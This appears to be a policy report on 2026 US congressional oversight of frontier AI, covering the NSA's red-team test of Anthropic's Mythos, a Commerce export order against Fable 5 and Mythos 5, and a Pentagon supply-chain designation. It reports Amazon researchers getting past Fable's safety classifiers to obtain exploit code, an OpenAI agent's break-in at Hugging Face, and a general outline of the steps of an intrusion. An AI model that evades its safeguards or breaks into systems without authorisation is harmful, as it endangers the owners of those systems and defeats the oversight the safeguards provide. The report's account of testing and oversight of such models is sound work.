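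Schumer had raised the third subject earlier in the year, when he asked the Department of Homeland Security for a plan by July 1 to help state and local governments withstand AI-enabled hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Schumer Presses DHS for Frontier AI Cyber Response Plan for SLTT Governments*. He sent the letter to Mullin, who had found the 2023 briefing very general and now ran the department. Schumer asked about much the same thing in September, so he was probably not satisfied with whatever he had received.

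Schumer announced the all-senators briefing without giving a date or naming the officials who would attend. No such session had been publicly reported by early December.

The second request came from the House in late October. Jamie Raskin of Maryland and Robert Garcia of California, the senior Democrats on the judiciary and oversight committees, asked the White House for a closed-door briefing by November 11. Their examples included a US strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children, and an incident in which American forces prepared to intercept a ship they had misidentified, which the two said could have started a war with China. But they mostly wanted to know about the White House's own use of chatbots, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. President Trump had reportedly asked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's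 xAI, how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president. Raskin and Garcia asked what records the White House keeps of such exchanges, who supplies its chatbots, and how it protects the data. It is unclear whether the White House agreed to meet them.

### What the minority can compel

Neither of Schumer's requests was legally binding. The majority party chairs the committees, and the chairs decide on hearings and, in most cases, subpoenas. In 2023 Schumer led the majority, and a President of his own party was willing to send the officials. In 2026 he was in the minority and could not compel a Republican administration to hold the same kind of session. His membership in the Gang of Eight was little help, because the notices restricted to that group would not normally cover how the government tests American AI models.

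Garcia and six Democratic colleagues on the oversight committee could also have used the seven-member statute to ask the Commerce Department for the testing framework. The statute would have been less useful for the questions he and Raskin asked, because it covers agencies and probably does not reach the President's own staff. It also entitles members to information but does not require anyone to appear and answer questions.

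Members of Congress can also arrange briefings without the executive branch. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who usually votes with the Democrats, organized a private briefing for both parties on what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). The speakers announced for September 16 were the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated a break-in by an OpenAI agent at the AI company Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus that plans to have developers, independent experts and officials brief lawmakers (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). A caucus is a voluntary group and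 cannot issue subpoenas. Outside experts can explain much about AI, but they cannot reveal what the NSA has found or what is in an unpublished framework.

Democratic committee chairs will gain the power to issue subpoenas in January 2027, when their party takes control of Congress after winning the November elections. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, has suggested in a letter that the Senate create a select committee on AI with "power and resources" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). If the Senate gave such a committee subpoena power and cleared staff, it could pursue findings from the Commerce Department or a company without having to show that the findings concerned "intelligence activities".

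The White House counsel told agencies that their employees need explicit White House permission before they testify to Congress. On November 20 the President signed an order that requires federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of any congressional request about their work or communications with the executive branch, and to follow its instructions on withholding material it considers privileged. A contractor that disobeys could lose its contracts and be unable to win new ones, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026). The administration argues that agencies will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if Congress might obtain it.

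For an AI developer with federal contracts, the order seems to restrict only part of the kind of briefing that Anthropic gave in May. The company could still show a committee what its model does, since that does not concern its government work. If members asked which agencies were using the model, or why CISA was not, the company would have to notify the White House and might have to withhold part of the answer. The order cannot take away Congress's subpoena power, but it threatens a company's revenue, so a company that has briefed Congress voluntarily may start to wait for a subpoena.

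### How many legislators to tell

The main argument for a wide briefing is that a law needs a majority in each chamber, and most of those votes belong to members outside the intelligence committees. The phone-records case showed the risk of members voting on something they don't understand. Hearing the same officials also gives senators a common starting point and makes it harder for any of them to claim later that nobody told them.

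However, officials say less to a larger audience, and with good reason, because one careless remark about an unrepaired flaw in a power grid could help an attacker. Events in 2026 gave limited support to the fear of leaks. Aides described both the April briefings and the May demonstration to reporters within days, but only in outline, and the published accounts contain no technical detail that would help a hacker. Even a very small audience did not guarantee silence. When the NSA's director briefed the two senior members of the Senate intelligence committee on Mythos, one of them told Politico that the briefing had happened.

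In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), who lead the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, object to closed sessions of any size. They consider it a serious mistake that Schumer did so much of the Senate's AI work behind closed doors in 2023. More than half of voters in the 2026 midterms told exit pollsters that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their choice, and voters cannot judge what senators do with information that voters never see. This objection is strong for policy and expert opinion, which was most of what the 2023 forums dealt with, but weaker for intelligence about a foreign laboratory or an unfixed flaw.

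Schumer's three subjects would be better handled separately than in one classified session. Most of the rules for testing models could be public, but not the test questions, because a developer could train a model to answer them. A briefing on China's access to chips could give all senators the conclusions and only the intelligence committees the sources. Plans to defend hospitals and water systems are the hardest to handle, because most of the people who have to carry them out have no security clearance.

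## The NSA's test of Mythos and its disclosure by a senator

At an open hearing on June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told the Senate Banking Committee that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, the director of the NSA. Warner is vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee and a member of the Gang of Eight, so people had good reason to take him seriously, but they could not check what he said.

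### The test behind the remark

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview, mainly so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time Anthropic expanded it on June 2, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026). WinBuzzer reported that about 150 organizations were joining, while Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) gave about 150 as the total after the expansion.

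Axios could not establish what the NSA was using Mythos for in April. Later accounts agree that some of the work was red-teaming, in which authorized testers attack an organization's own systems to find weak points before a real intruder does. On June 23 an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies on the tests and that the tests took place through Glasswing. SecurityWeek carried the story as *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*.

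Neither the NSA nor Anthropic has published the date of the test. It almost certainly took place before June 11, probably between April and early June. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* and it-daily's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Allegedly Breaches NSA Systems* date the test to June 11, but that is when Warner made his remark at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing *AI and the American Dream* (2026). The hearing began at 10 a.m. If the test had happened that day, the NSA would have had to run it for hours, report the result to Rudd and have Rudd tell Warner before he spoke.

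The error matters because both outlets used the test to explain the government's June 12 export order. A test on June 11 would look like an obvious trigger. If the NSA had known the result for weeks, the test may still have influenced the order, but it doesn't explain the timing.

### Finding a flaw and breaking in

The official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker might be able to use. To get from there to what most people would call a break-in, an attacker has to go through several steps:

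1. Find a flaw, such as a program that fails to check what a user types into it.
2. Write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the system do something it should forbid.
3. Get the exploit to work on the actual target, with its particular settings and defenses, and so gain a foothold.
4. Move from the foothold to the secret files or to control of the system, often by combining several flaws, before anyone notices.

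The official confirmed only that Mythos found vulnerabilities, while Warner's phrase "broke into" implies that it also used them to gain access. Both accounts could be true, because the official did not deny that Mythos exploited the flaws or say how long it took. The official also gave no number of systems, so "certain vulnerabilities" neither supports nor contradicts "almost all".

What the result means also depends on where the testers started. Agencies normally keep classified networks separate from the public internet, so an outside attacker must first get onto them, perhaps through an infected device or a disloyal employee. A red team may skip that step and start with a connection and an ordinary user's account. If the NSA's testers did so, the result would mean that Mythos makes an insider far more dangerous. That would be bad news for the NSA, where Edward Snowden worked as a contractor,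 but it would not mean that a hacker abroad could do the same. It is also unclear from the public accounts how much of the work Mythos did by itself and how much the testers did.

Skilled people can also break into systems quickly. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described a two-person test team that got into a weapon system in one hour and took full control of it in one day. The remark about hours rather than weeks suggests Rudd was comparing Mythos with slower human teams. It is hard to say how much the model added without knowing how long those teams took and which systems they tested.

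The public evidence makes it plausible that Mythos found serious flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, judged Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offense than any model it had tested before. In earlier evaluations, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Classified networks run a lot of ordinary commercial software, so Mythos would probably find flaws there too. But this evidence is far from proof that it got into almost all of those networks.

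In a red-team exercise, the owner of the network gives permission and the testers report what they find. They may get into a real system and open real files without any secret reaching an adversary, so none of this amounts to a breach in the usual sense. Warner's sentence is consistent with such an exercise, but a reader who didn't know about the test could easily think it described an attack.

### How the claim changed as it spread

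Warner brought up Mythos to argue that the government should require frontier models to be tested before release. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* gives a longer version of his remarks, in which he says "thank God it was Anthropic" and warns against depending on voluntary testing by "a less ethical CEO". The four witnesses were a lawyer for a technology trade group, fellows from two think tanks, and the co-director of the research institute AI Now. None of them spoke for the government, so none was in a position to confirm or correct what he said about the NSA.

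The Economist quoted the sentence on June 14, in an article by its defense editor, Shashank Joshi. The quotation went viral about a week later. Social media users removed the context and turned a senator's account of a conversation into an official announcement, "NSA confirms a breach", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Joshi responded that reading the quotation literally would be a mistake, and that he should have added caveats.

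News sites made smaller changes:

- Mishra (2026), in *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, lost the word "almost" from the headline, though not from the text.
- Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* moved the hearing to the Senate intelligence committee. It also turned "our" classified systems, which could mean the whole government's, into those run by the NSA and Cyber Command, the military command that Rudd also leads.
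- International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* wrote that the model had penetrated nearly every system "it was tested against". This is a much weaker claim if the agencies tested only a few systems. It may well be closer to what Rudd meant, but Warner did not say it.

Some of the corrections were also unreliable, and these were too reassuring. Joshi had reasoned that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". Tom's Hardware reported this inference as fact and added that the conditions were simulated. Virtual Uncle concluded that the NSA had tested Mythos on replicas of its classified networks, but gave no source. The officials' accounts instead suggest that the tests involved real systems. The official who spoke to the Associated Press described flaws in highly sensitive government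 systems, and a US official told Joshi that the testers were checking the security of internal networks.

Joshi's official, who may have been the same person, also said that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, as Defense One reported. By Joshi's account, Rudd did use the wording about hours and weeks, but the official said Rudd was describing a red-team exercise. If so, the correction applied more to the people who had announced a breach than to Warner, whose published words do not mention an outside attack. It left open whether Warner was right about "almost all".

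### What members of Congress may disclose

There is no public evidence that Warner broke a rule. The NSA has not said whether the result was classified, and Rudd may have given it to Warner in a form he was free to repeat. It is also unclear whether they spoke at Rudd's Mythos briefing for the committee's two senior members or on another occasion.

Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for any speech or debate in either chamber, so prosecutors and private litigants cannot take them to court over it. The clause also covers committee hearings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed the rest in its record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the clause protected Gravel and the aide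 who helped him at the meeting, but not their arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) the Court likewise refused to extend the clause to a senator's press releases and newsletters. A senator who reveals a secret at a hearing is therefore much safer from prosecution than one who reveals it in an interview.

The clause still allows the Senate to punish its own members. Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which created the intelligence committee, prohibits senators and staff from disclosing classified information the committee holds about lawful intelligence activities if the committee has determined that the information should stay secret. It makes exceptions for closed sessions of the Senate and for sharing that the committee authorizes. The Senate's ethics committee must investigate violations. For a significant breach, it recommends a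 penalty to the full Senate, which can censure the senator, remove them from a committee or, by a two-thirds vote, expel them.

Section 8 also gives the committee, but no individual senator, a lawful way to release classified information. If the committee votes to release information that the executive branch wants to protect, it must consult the party leaders and notify the President, who has five days to object. The President must object personally and in writing, and certify that the harm to the national interest outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The question can then go to the full Senate, which debates it behind closed doors and decides.

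Clause 11 of House Rule X gives the House intelligence committee much the same procedure, including the five-day wait, the appeal to the full chamber and the ethics investigation. The committee used it in January 2018, when its Republican majority voted to release a memo criticizing the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. President Trump approved the release, and the memo became public four days after the vote, so the procedure can evidently be quick when the President agrees. The episode also showed that a majority can use the procedure selectively, since the Democrats' reply came out three weeks later, with redactions.

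Ron Wyden's warnings about the phone-records program were so careful that few people could tell what he meant. Warner gave an easily understood conclusion but not the details needed to check it. A member who wants to alert the public to a secret finding will often have to choose one of these approaches, unless the committee votes to release more.

### Why the NSA could not easily correct the record

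The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment to the Associated Press. Suppose Warner had exaggerated, and the testers had got into four of thirty systems. The NSA could correct him only by admitting to the four, and foreign intelligence services would learn that looking for a way in was worth their time. If he was right, confirming it would be worse. If the agency denied only false claims, its next refusal to comment would look like a confirmation, so an agency in this position usually refuses to discuss any such claims.

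The NSA may have had another reason to stay silent. WinBuzzer relayed a Financial Times report that the agency was also using Mythos for attacks, with help from about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working there. Neither the NSA nor Anthropic has confirmed this. If it is true, a detailed account of the flaws Mythos can exploit would also help the NSA's targets defend themselves.

An anonymous official can partly correct a claim without committing the agency to anything. But readers then have the official's word against Warner's, and neither is impartial. Warner was arguing for a new law, and an official has reason to make the government's networks sound less exposed. A correction also tends to reach fewer people than the original claim, as an editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, told Straight Arrow.

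Agencies find it easier to issue general warnings. On June 22 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that frontier models could sharply change the threat from cyberattacks within months. This warning is useful to people who run company networks, but it does not help anyone judge Warner's claim.

The 2018 audit of weapon systems suggests a better approach. It reported how long the testers took and how far they got, but did not name the systems. Once the NSA had repaired the worst flaws, it could say whether its testers started inside the network, whether they gained access or only found flaws, and how the time taken compared with that of earlier tests by people. Even this would reveal a little, and the NSA might reasonably withhold the share of systems affected. Meanwhile, the intelligence committees can ask for the test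 report and have their cleared staff compare it with what Rudd told Warner, which would at least settle the facts for the members who oversee the agency.

### Acting on the result

A 2022 presidential memorandum had already given the NSA's director the power to order other agencies to deal with known weaknesses in national security systems, which include classified networks. The government therefore did not need a new statute to repair its own networks.

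The NSA's access to the model was less secure. The official cited by Joshi said the agency's red teams were among those that lost Mythos in June, because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. Defense One reported that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements, and The Next Web reported that it had authorization to keep using Mythos on classified networks. Either way, the test had depended on a developer's willingness to take part. If another company had built the first model with these abilities and not shared it, no statute would have let the NSA demand a copy. This was Warner's argument for mandatory testing, and it holds even if Mythos only found the flaws and never broke into the systems.

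By August the administration was treating the danger as one that any new model might pose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it called in executives from the largest developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and told them the government would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to break into classified American systems. That month Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask how it was judging whether a model threatened national security, according to his office's announcement, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

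## The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the day after Senator Warner described the NSA's test of Mythos, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The United States had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Commerce relied on rules that mostly deal with goods, software and technical files crossing a border, and it did not explain what danger it had found.

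### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic had released the models on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful hacking work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive use.

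Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and accounts of what happened next differ. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable and the company refused. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding about a minor finding.

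The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic wrote that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it had received no details of the security concern and only verbal evidence of a single narrow jailbreak. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Allies also lost access. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing the models when they went offline, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

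On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Users regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

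DW reported that Lutnick wrote he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security problems proactively. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. The company promised agencies earlier access to its most capable models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for their own research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so it is unclear how much of it Commerce had demanded.

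### How an is-informed letter works

The Export Administration Regulations set out which products need a license before they can go to particular countries, customers or uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. A company normally works out from the published rules whether a sale needs a license. BIS can also use an is-informed letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a license for transactions that did not previously require one. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or a comment period. The company may apply for a license but cannot go ahead with those transactions until it gets one.

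Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it published wider restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Secrecy makes sense in those cases because if a buyer is a front for a weapons program, a public notice would reveal that American agencies had discovered it, and its owners could set up another. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national without naming a buyer, and the shutdown made it public within hours. After that, secrecy could protect only the government's evidence, if it had any beyond Amazon's report.

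Few officials have to agree to an is-informed letter. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licenses, but BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House hearing in July that a letter does not need their formal approval. S&P Global (2026) reported that he confirmed the Anthropic order had not gone through interagency review.

### The two authorities that Commerce cited

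Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, which allowed outside lawyers to examine its legal basis. Lutnick had cited one statute and one regulation.

The statute was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws seems a fair example of what Congress had in mind. But the power applies to technologies the government has identified through a process, set out in the same section, that involves several departments and a public comment period. It is unclear whether Fable and Mythos, or AI models in general, ever went through that process.

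The word "technology" poses another difficulty, because in export law it means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, such as the drawings for a machine tool. An analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), points out that Lutnick did not identify the other item. A model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy, are the part of it that best fits the definition. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 had put the weights of advanced models under export control. In May 2025, about a year before the order, the Trump administration announced that it was abandoning that rule, which had been the clearest basis for controlling a model.

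The regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a license for any item subject to the export regulations when there is an unacceptable risk that it will be diverted to military-intelligence uses or users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for finding such a risk. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found it odd that Lutnick had used a rule about a few countries to impose worldwide restrictions. His order applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Russian intelligence officer, and he did not explain which military-intelligence uses worried him.

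The government could answer that people can easily hide who they are online. A Chinese military hacker might open an account through a front company in Canada, so a license requirement for China alone would not keep the hacker out. Lutnick's reference to "diversion" fits that reasoning. Officials also reportedly feared that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos, although Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautioned that the report came from a single source and that Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with it. Even if the report was right, the same hacker could pose as an American, and the order left Americans free to use the models. A hostile military could also get almost any product sold online by using a false name, so this argument would let BIS use a rule about a handful of countries to stop nearly all foreign software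 sales.

Anthropic might have defended itself by claiming an exemption for software that is already widely available, which Harvard Law Review considered plausible. A cautious lawyer might not rely much on this defense, because Anthropic sold public access to Fable 5 but never distributed the model itself. To claim the exemption, the company would have to argue that giving people access counts as distributing the software, which is close to what Commerce was arguing. The exemption would not have helped with Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

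### Does using a model "release" it?

To cover foreign nationals inside the United States, the order depended on the concept of a deemed export. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. If an engineer at an American chip company shows a secret design to an Iranian colleague, the company has exported the design to Iran, even though the design has not left the building.

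Fable users send prompts and get answers, but never see the model's weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review pointed to a 2016 rule in which BIS said that a quick glimpse of an item does not necessarily release it. Merely being able to access a technology does not count as a release either, since nothing about it has yet been revealed. BIS had also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions are still on the BIS website, and Mayer Brown noted that companies widely rely on them.

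Many legislators seem to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill would be largely pointless if BIS already had that power. This is not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. But the advisory opinions already existed when Congress passed the 2018 Act. If Congress approved any interpretation by staying silent, as the government once argued it had with phone records, it approved the narrower one.

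The government would likely reply by pointing to distillation, the training of one AI model on the answers of another. A foreign laboratory could ask Fable a vast number of questions and use the answers to give its own model some of the same abilities. Anthropic has itself warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities abroad, Commerce could argue that access to the model amounts to a slow release of it.

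Harvard Law Review countered with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which is close to unreadable. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of effort. The same logic would seem to cover distillation, which is also laborious. Because distillation takes so many questions, it is a good reason to restrict customers who send millions of them, but a poor reason to cut off a law firm that sends a few hundred.

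Rozenshtein raised a narrower theory that avoids the problem of release. An answer from the model may itself be "technology" if it contains information needed to develop or use something that export law controls, such as software for cyberattacks. If Fable wrote a working exploit for someone in Moscow, Anthropic would clearly have sent that person something. This is probably the government's best argument, but it supports controlling only dangerous answers. To justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick had also listed the models themselves as the controlled items, not their outputs.

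The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, because giving them access is probably a release. But the company might need these employees to repair the safeguards, and Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the 1977 law behind most American sanctions. Lutnick did not cite it, but the government might use it if a court rejected the export theory. In some ways it goes further than the export regulations, since it covers dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury Department's Russia sanctions already extend to certain cloud-based services, and restricting those is much closer to cutting off an AI service than anything in the export regulations.

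IEEPA has other limits. The Berman Amendment bars the President from using it to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films, and a model's answers arguably qualify. The most relevant emergency already in force, under Executive Order 13873, concerns foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information technology. Harvard Law Review pointed out that the order was meant for imports and that agencies must identify particular adversaries under it, so it's an odd basis for restricting use of an American product by everyone abroad. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

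The President could declare a new emergency about AI, but would have to do it publicly and report to Congress. This would have informed legislators far better than a private letter did. However, the government would have acted somewhat more slowly and lost most of the secrecy, and a judge might still have found that the Berman Amendment protected the models.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

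Anthropic complied and negotiated, while one of its customers challenged the order in court. Legion LegalTech, of San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Fable 5. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., to have the order set aside, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

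Legion claimed that the order exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable was protected as informational material. The 2018 Act would have made the suit harder, as it does for suits unrelated to AI, because it exempts most of what Commerce does under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. Courts can still stop an agency that has clearly exceeded its powers, but proving that is harder than proving that a decision was unreasonable.

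Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court did not answer that question, so Commerce remains free to use the same theory again. A future challenge could easily end without a ruling too, since this order lasted 18 days and few federal lawsuits are decided that quickly.

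### What Congress learned

The duty to inform the intelligence committees may have covered anything an intelligence agency contributed to the decision, but probably not the export order itself. Neither provision Lutnick cited required him to notify a committee before acting. It is unclear whether officials briefed any members privately in June.

Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Kessler in public at a budget hearing, which S&P Global reported on July 17, more than two weeks after the controls ended. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington, asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own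 analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center.

His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. The company wrote on June 30 that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Perhaps CAISI thought the underlying model was so dangerous that even a small gap in strong safeguards was unacceptable, or perhaps Anthropic made CAISI's views sound more favorable than they were. The committee could find out by asking for the assessment and checking whether CAISI wrote it before or after June 12.

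The export law's confidentiality clause, 50 U.S.C. § 4820(h), mainly keeps companies' licensing information from the public. But it appears to let either the chair or the senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction over exports request information that Commerce has obtained under the export laws. If so, Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, could request Anthropic's correspondence with BIS without Republican support. It is less clear whether he could request CAISI's assessment, because government researchers produced it themselves.

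Meeks complained at the hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Some Republicans were also unhappy with the bureau. The bureau wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, and Keith Self of Texas asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

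### The supply-chain designation

The Defense Department had acted against Anthropic a few months earlier under a statute that does require notice to Congress. The department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic would not drop its bans on using them for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 the President told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. He signed a formal designation on March 3.

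Hegseth relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress enacted to keep sabotaged equipment and code out of national security systems. The statute lets the Secretary exclude a supplier without the usual procedures, but only after determining in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The Secretary must also notify the appropriate congressional committees and explain in the notice which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they would not have worked.

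Hegseth sent the notices, but Judge Rita Lin found on August 27 that the six letters were identical and lacked that discussion (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Lin rejected the government's argument that its procedural errors were harmless, writing that the committees' failure to ask for more did not show what they would have done "if briefed as required".

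Lin's other objections were more fundamental. The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she did not think a supplier became an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. No one disputed that Anthropic could not access or alter its models once the department had installed them. She also held that the government had punished the company for its speech and denied it due process.

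On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sided with the department by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The ruling let the department bar Claude under a 2018 procurement law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a risk the Act covered. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* described this as a broad reading of the Act. The decision did not overturn Lin's ruling, which applied a different statute, though a headline such as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) might suggest that it did.

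Hegseth's notices seem to have given the committees little useful information, but they created a written record that Lin could compare with the statute's requirements. Lutnick had no similar duty to explain himself to Congress, so a court could not have faulted him for an incomplete notice.

### A fast response or a stretch of the law

The argument for the order starts with Hoefer's point that nobody can take back a dangerous capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. The NSA's test had given officials reason to take the Mythos models seriously. According to Sacks, they asked Anthropic to act before ordering it to. Congress had not given them the power to block a model's release, and the letter was one of the few tools that could take effect the same day. Within three weeks, Fable had a better classifier and the government had several new promises.

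The argument against the order is that the evidence for it looks thin. When Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own older and much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it had some outside support. According to Hoefer, a security researcher who had seen the work disputed that it was a jailbreak at all. A group of cybersecurity experts also urged the government to reverse the order, warning that it weakened American defenders without doing much to hold back adversaries, according to *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* in the newsletter keepingpacenews.

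If the government wanted to keep adversaries from gaining new abilities, restricting one model does little when they can get the same help from another. If a dangerous ability is enough to justify an order, it doesn't matter that other models have it too, but then the government should have restricted those models as well. Rozenshtein wrote that it reportedly had no plans to do so. That made it easier to suspect a grudge, especially after Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out.

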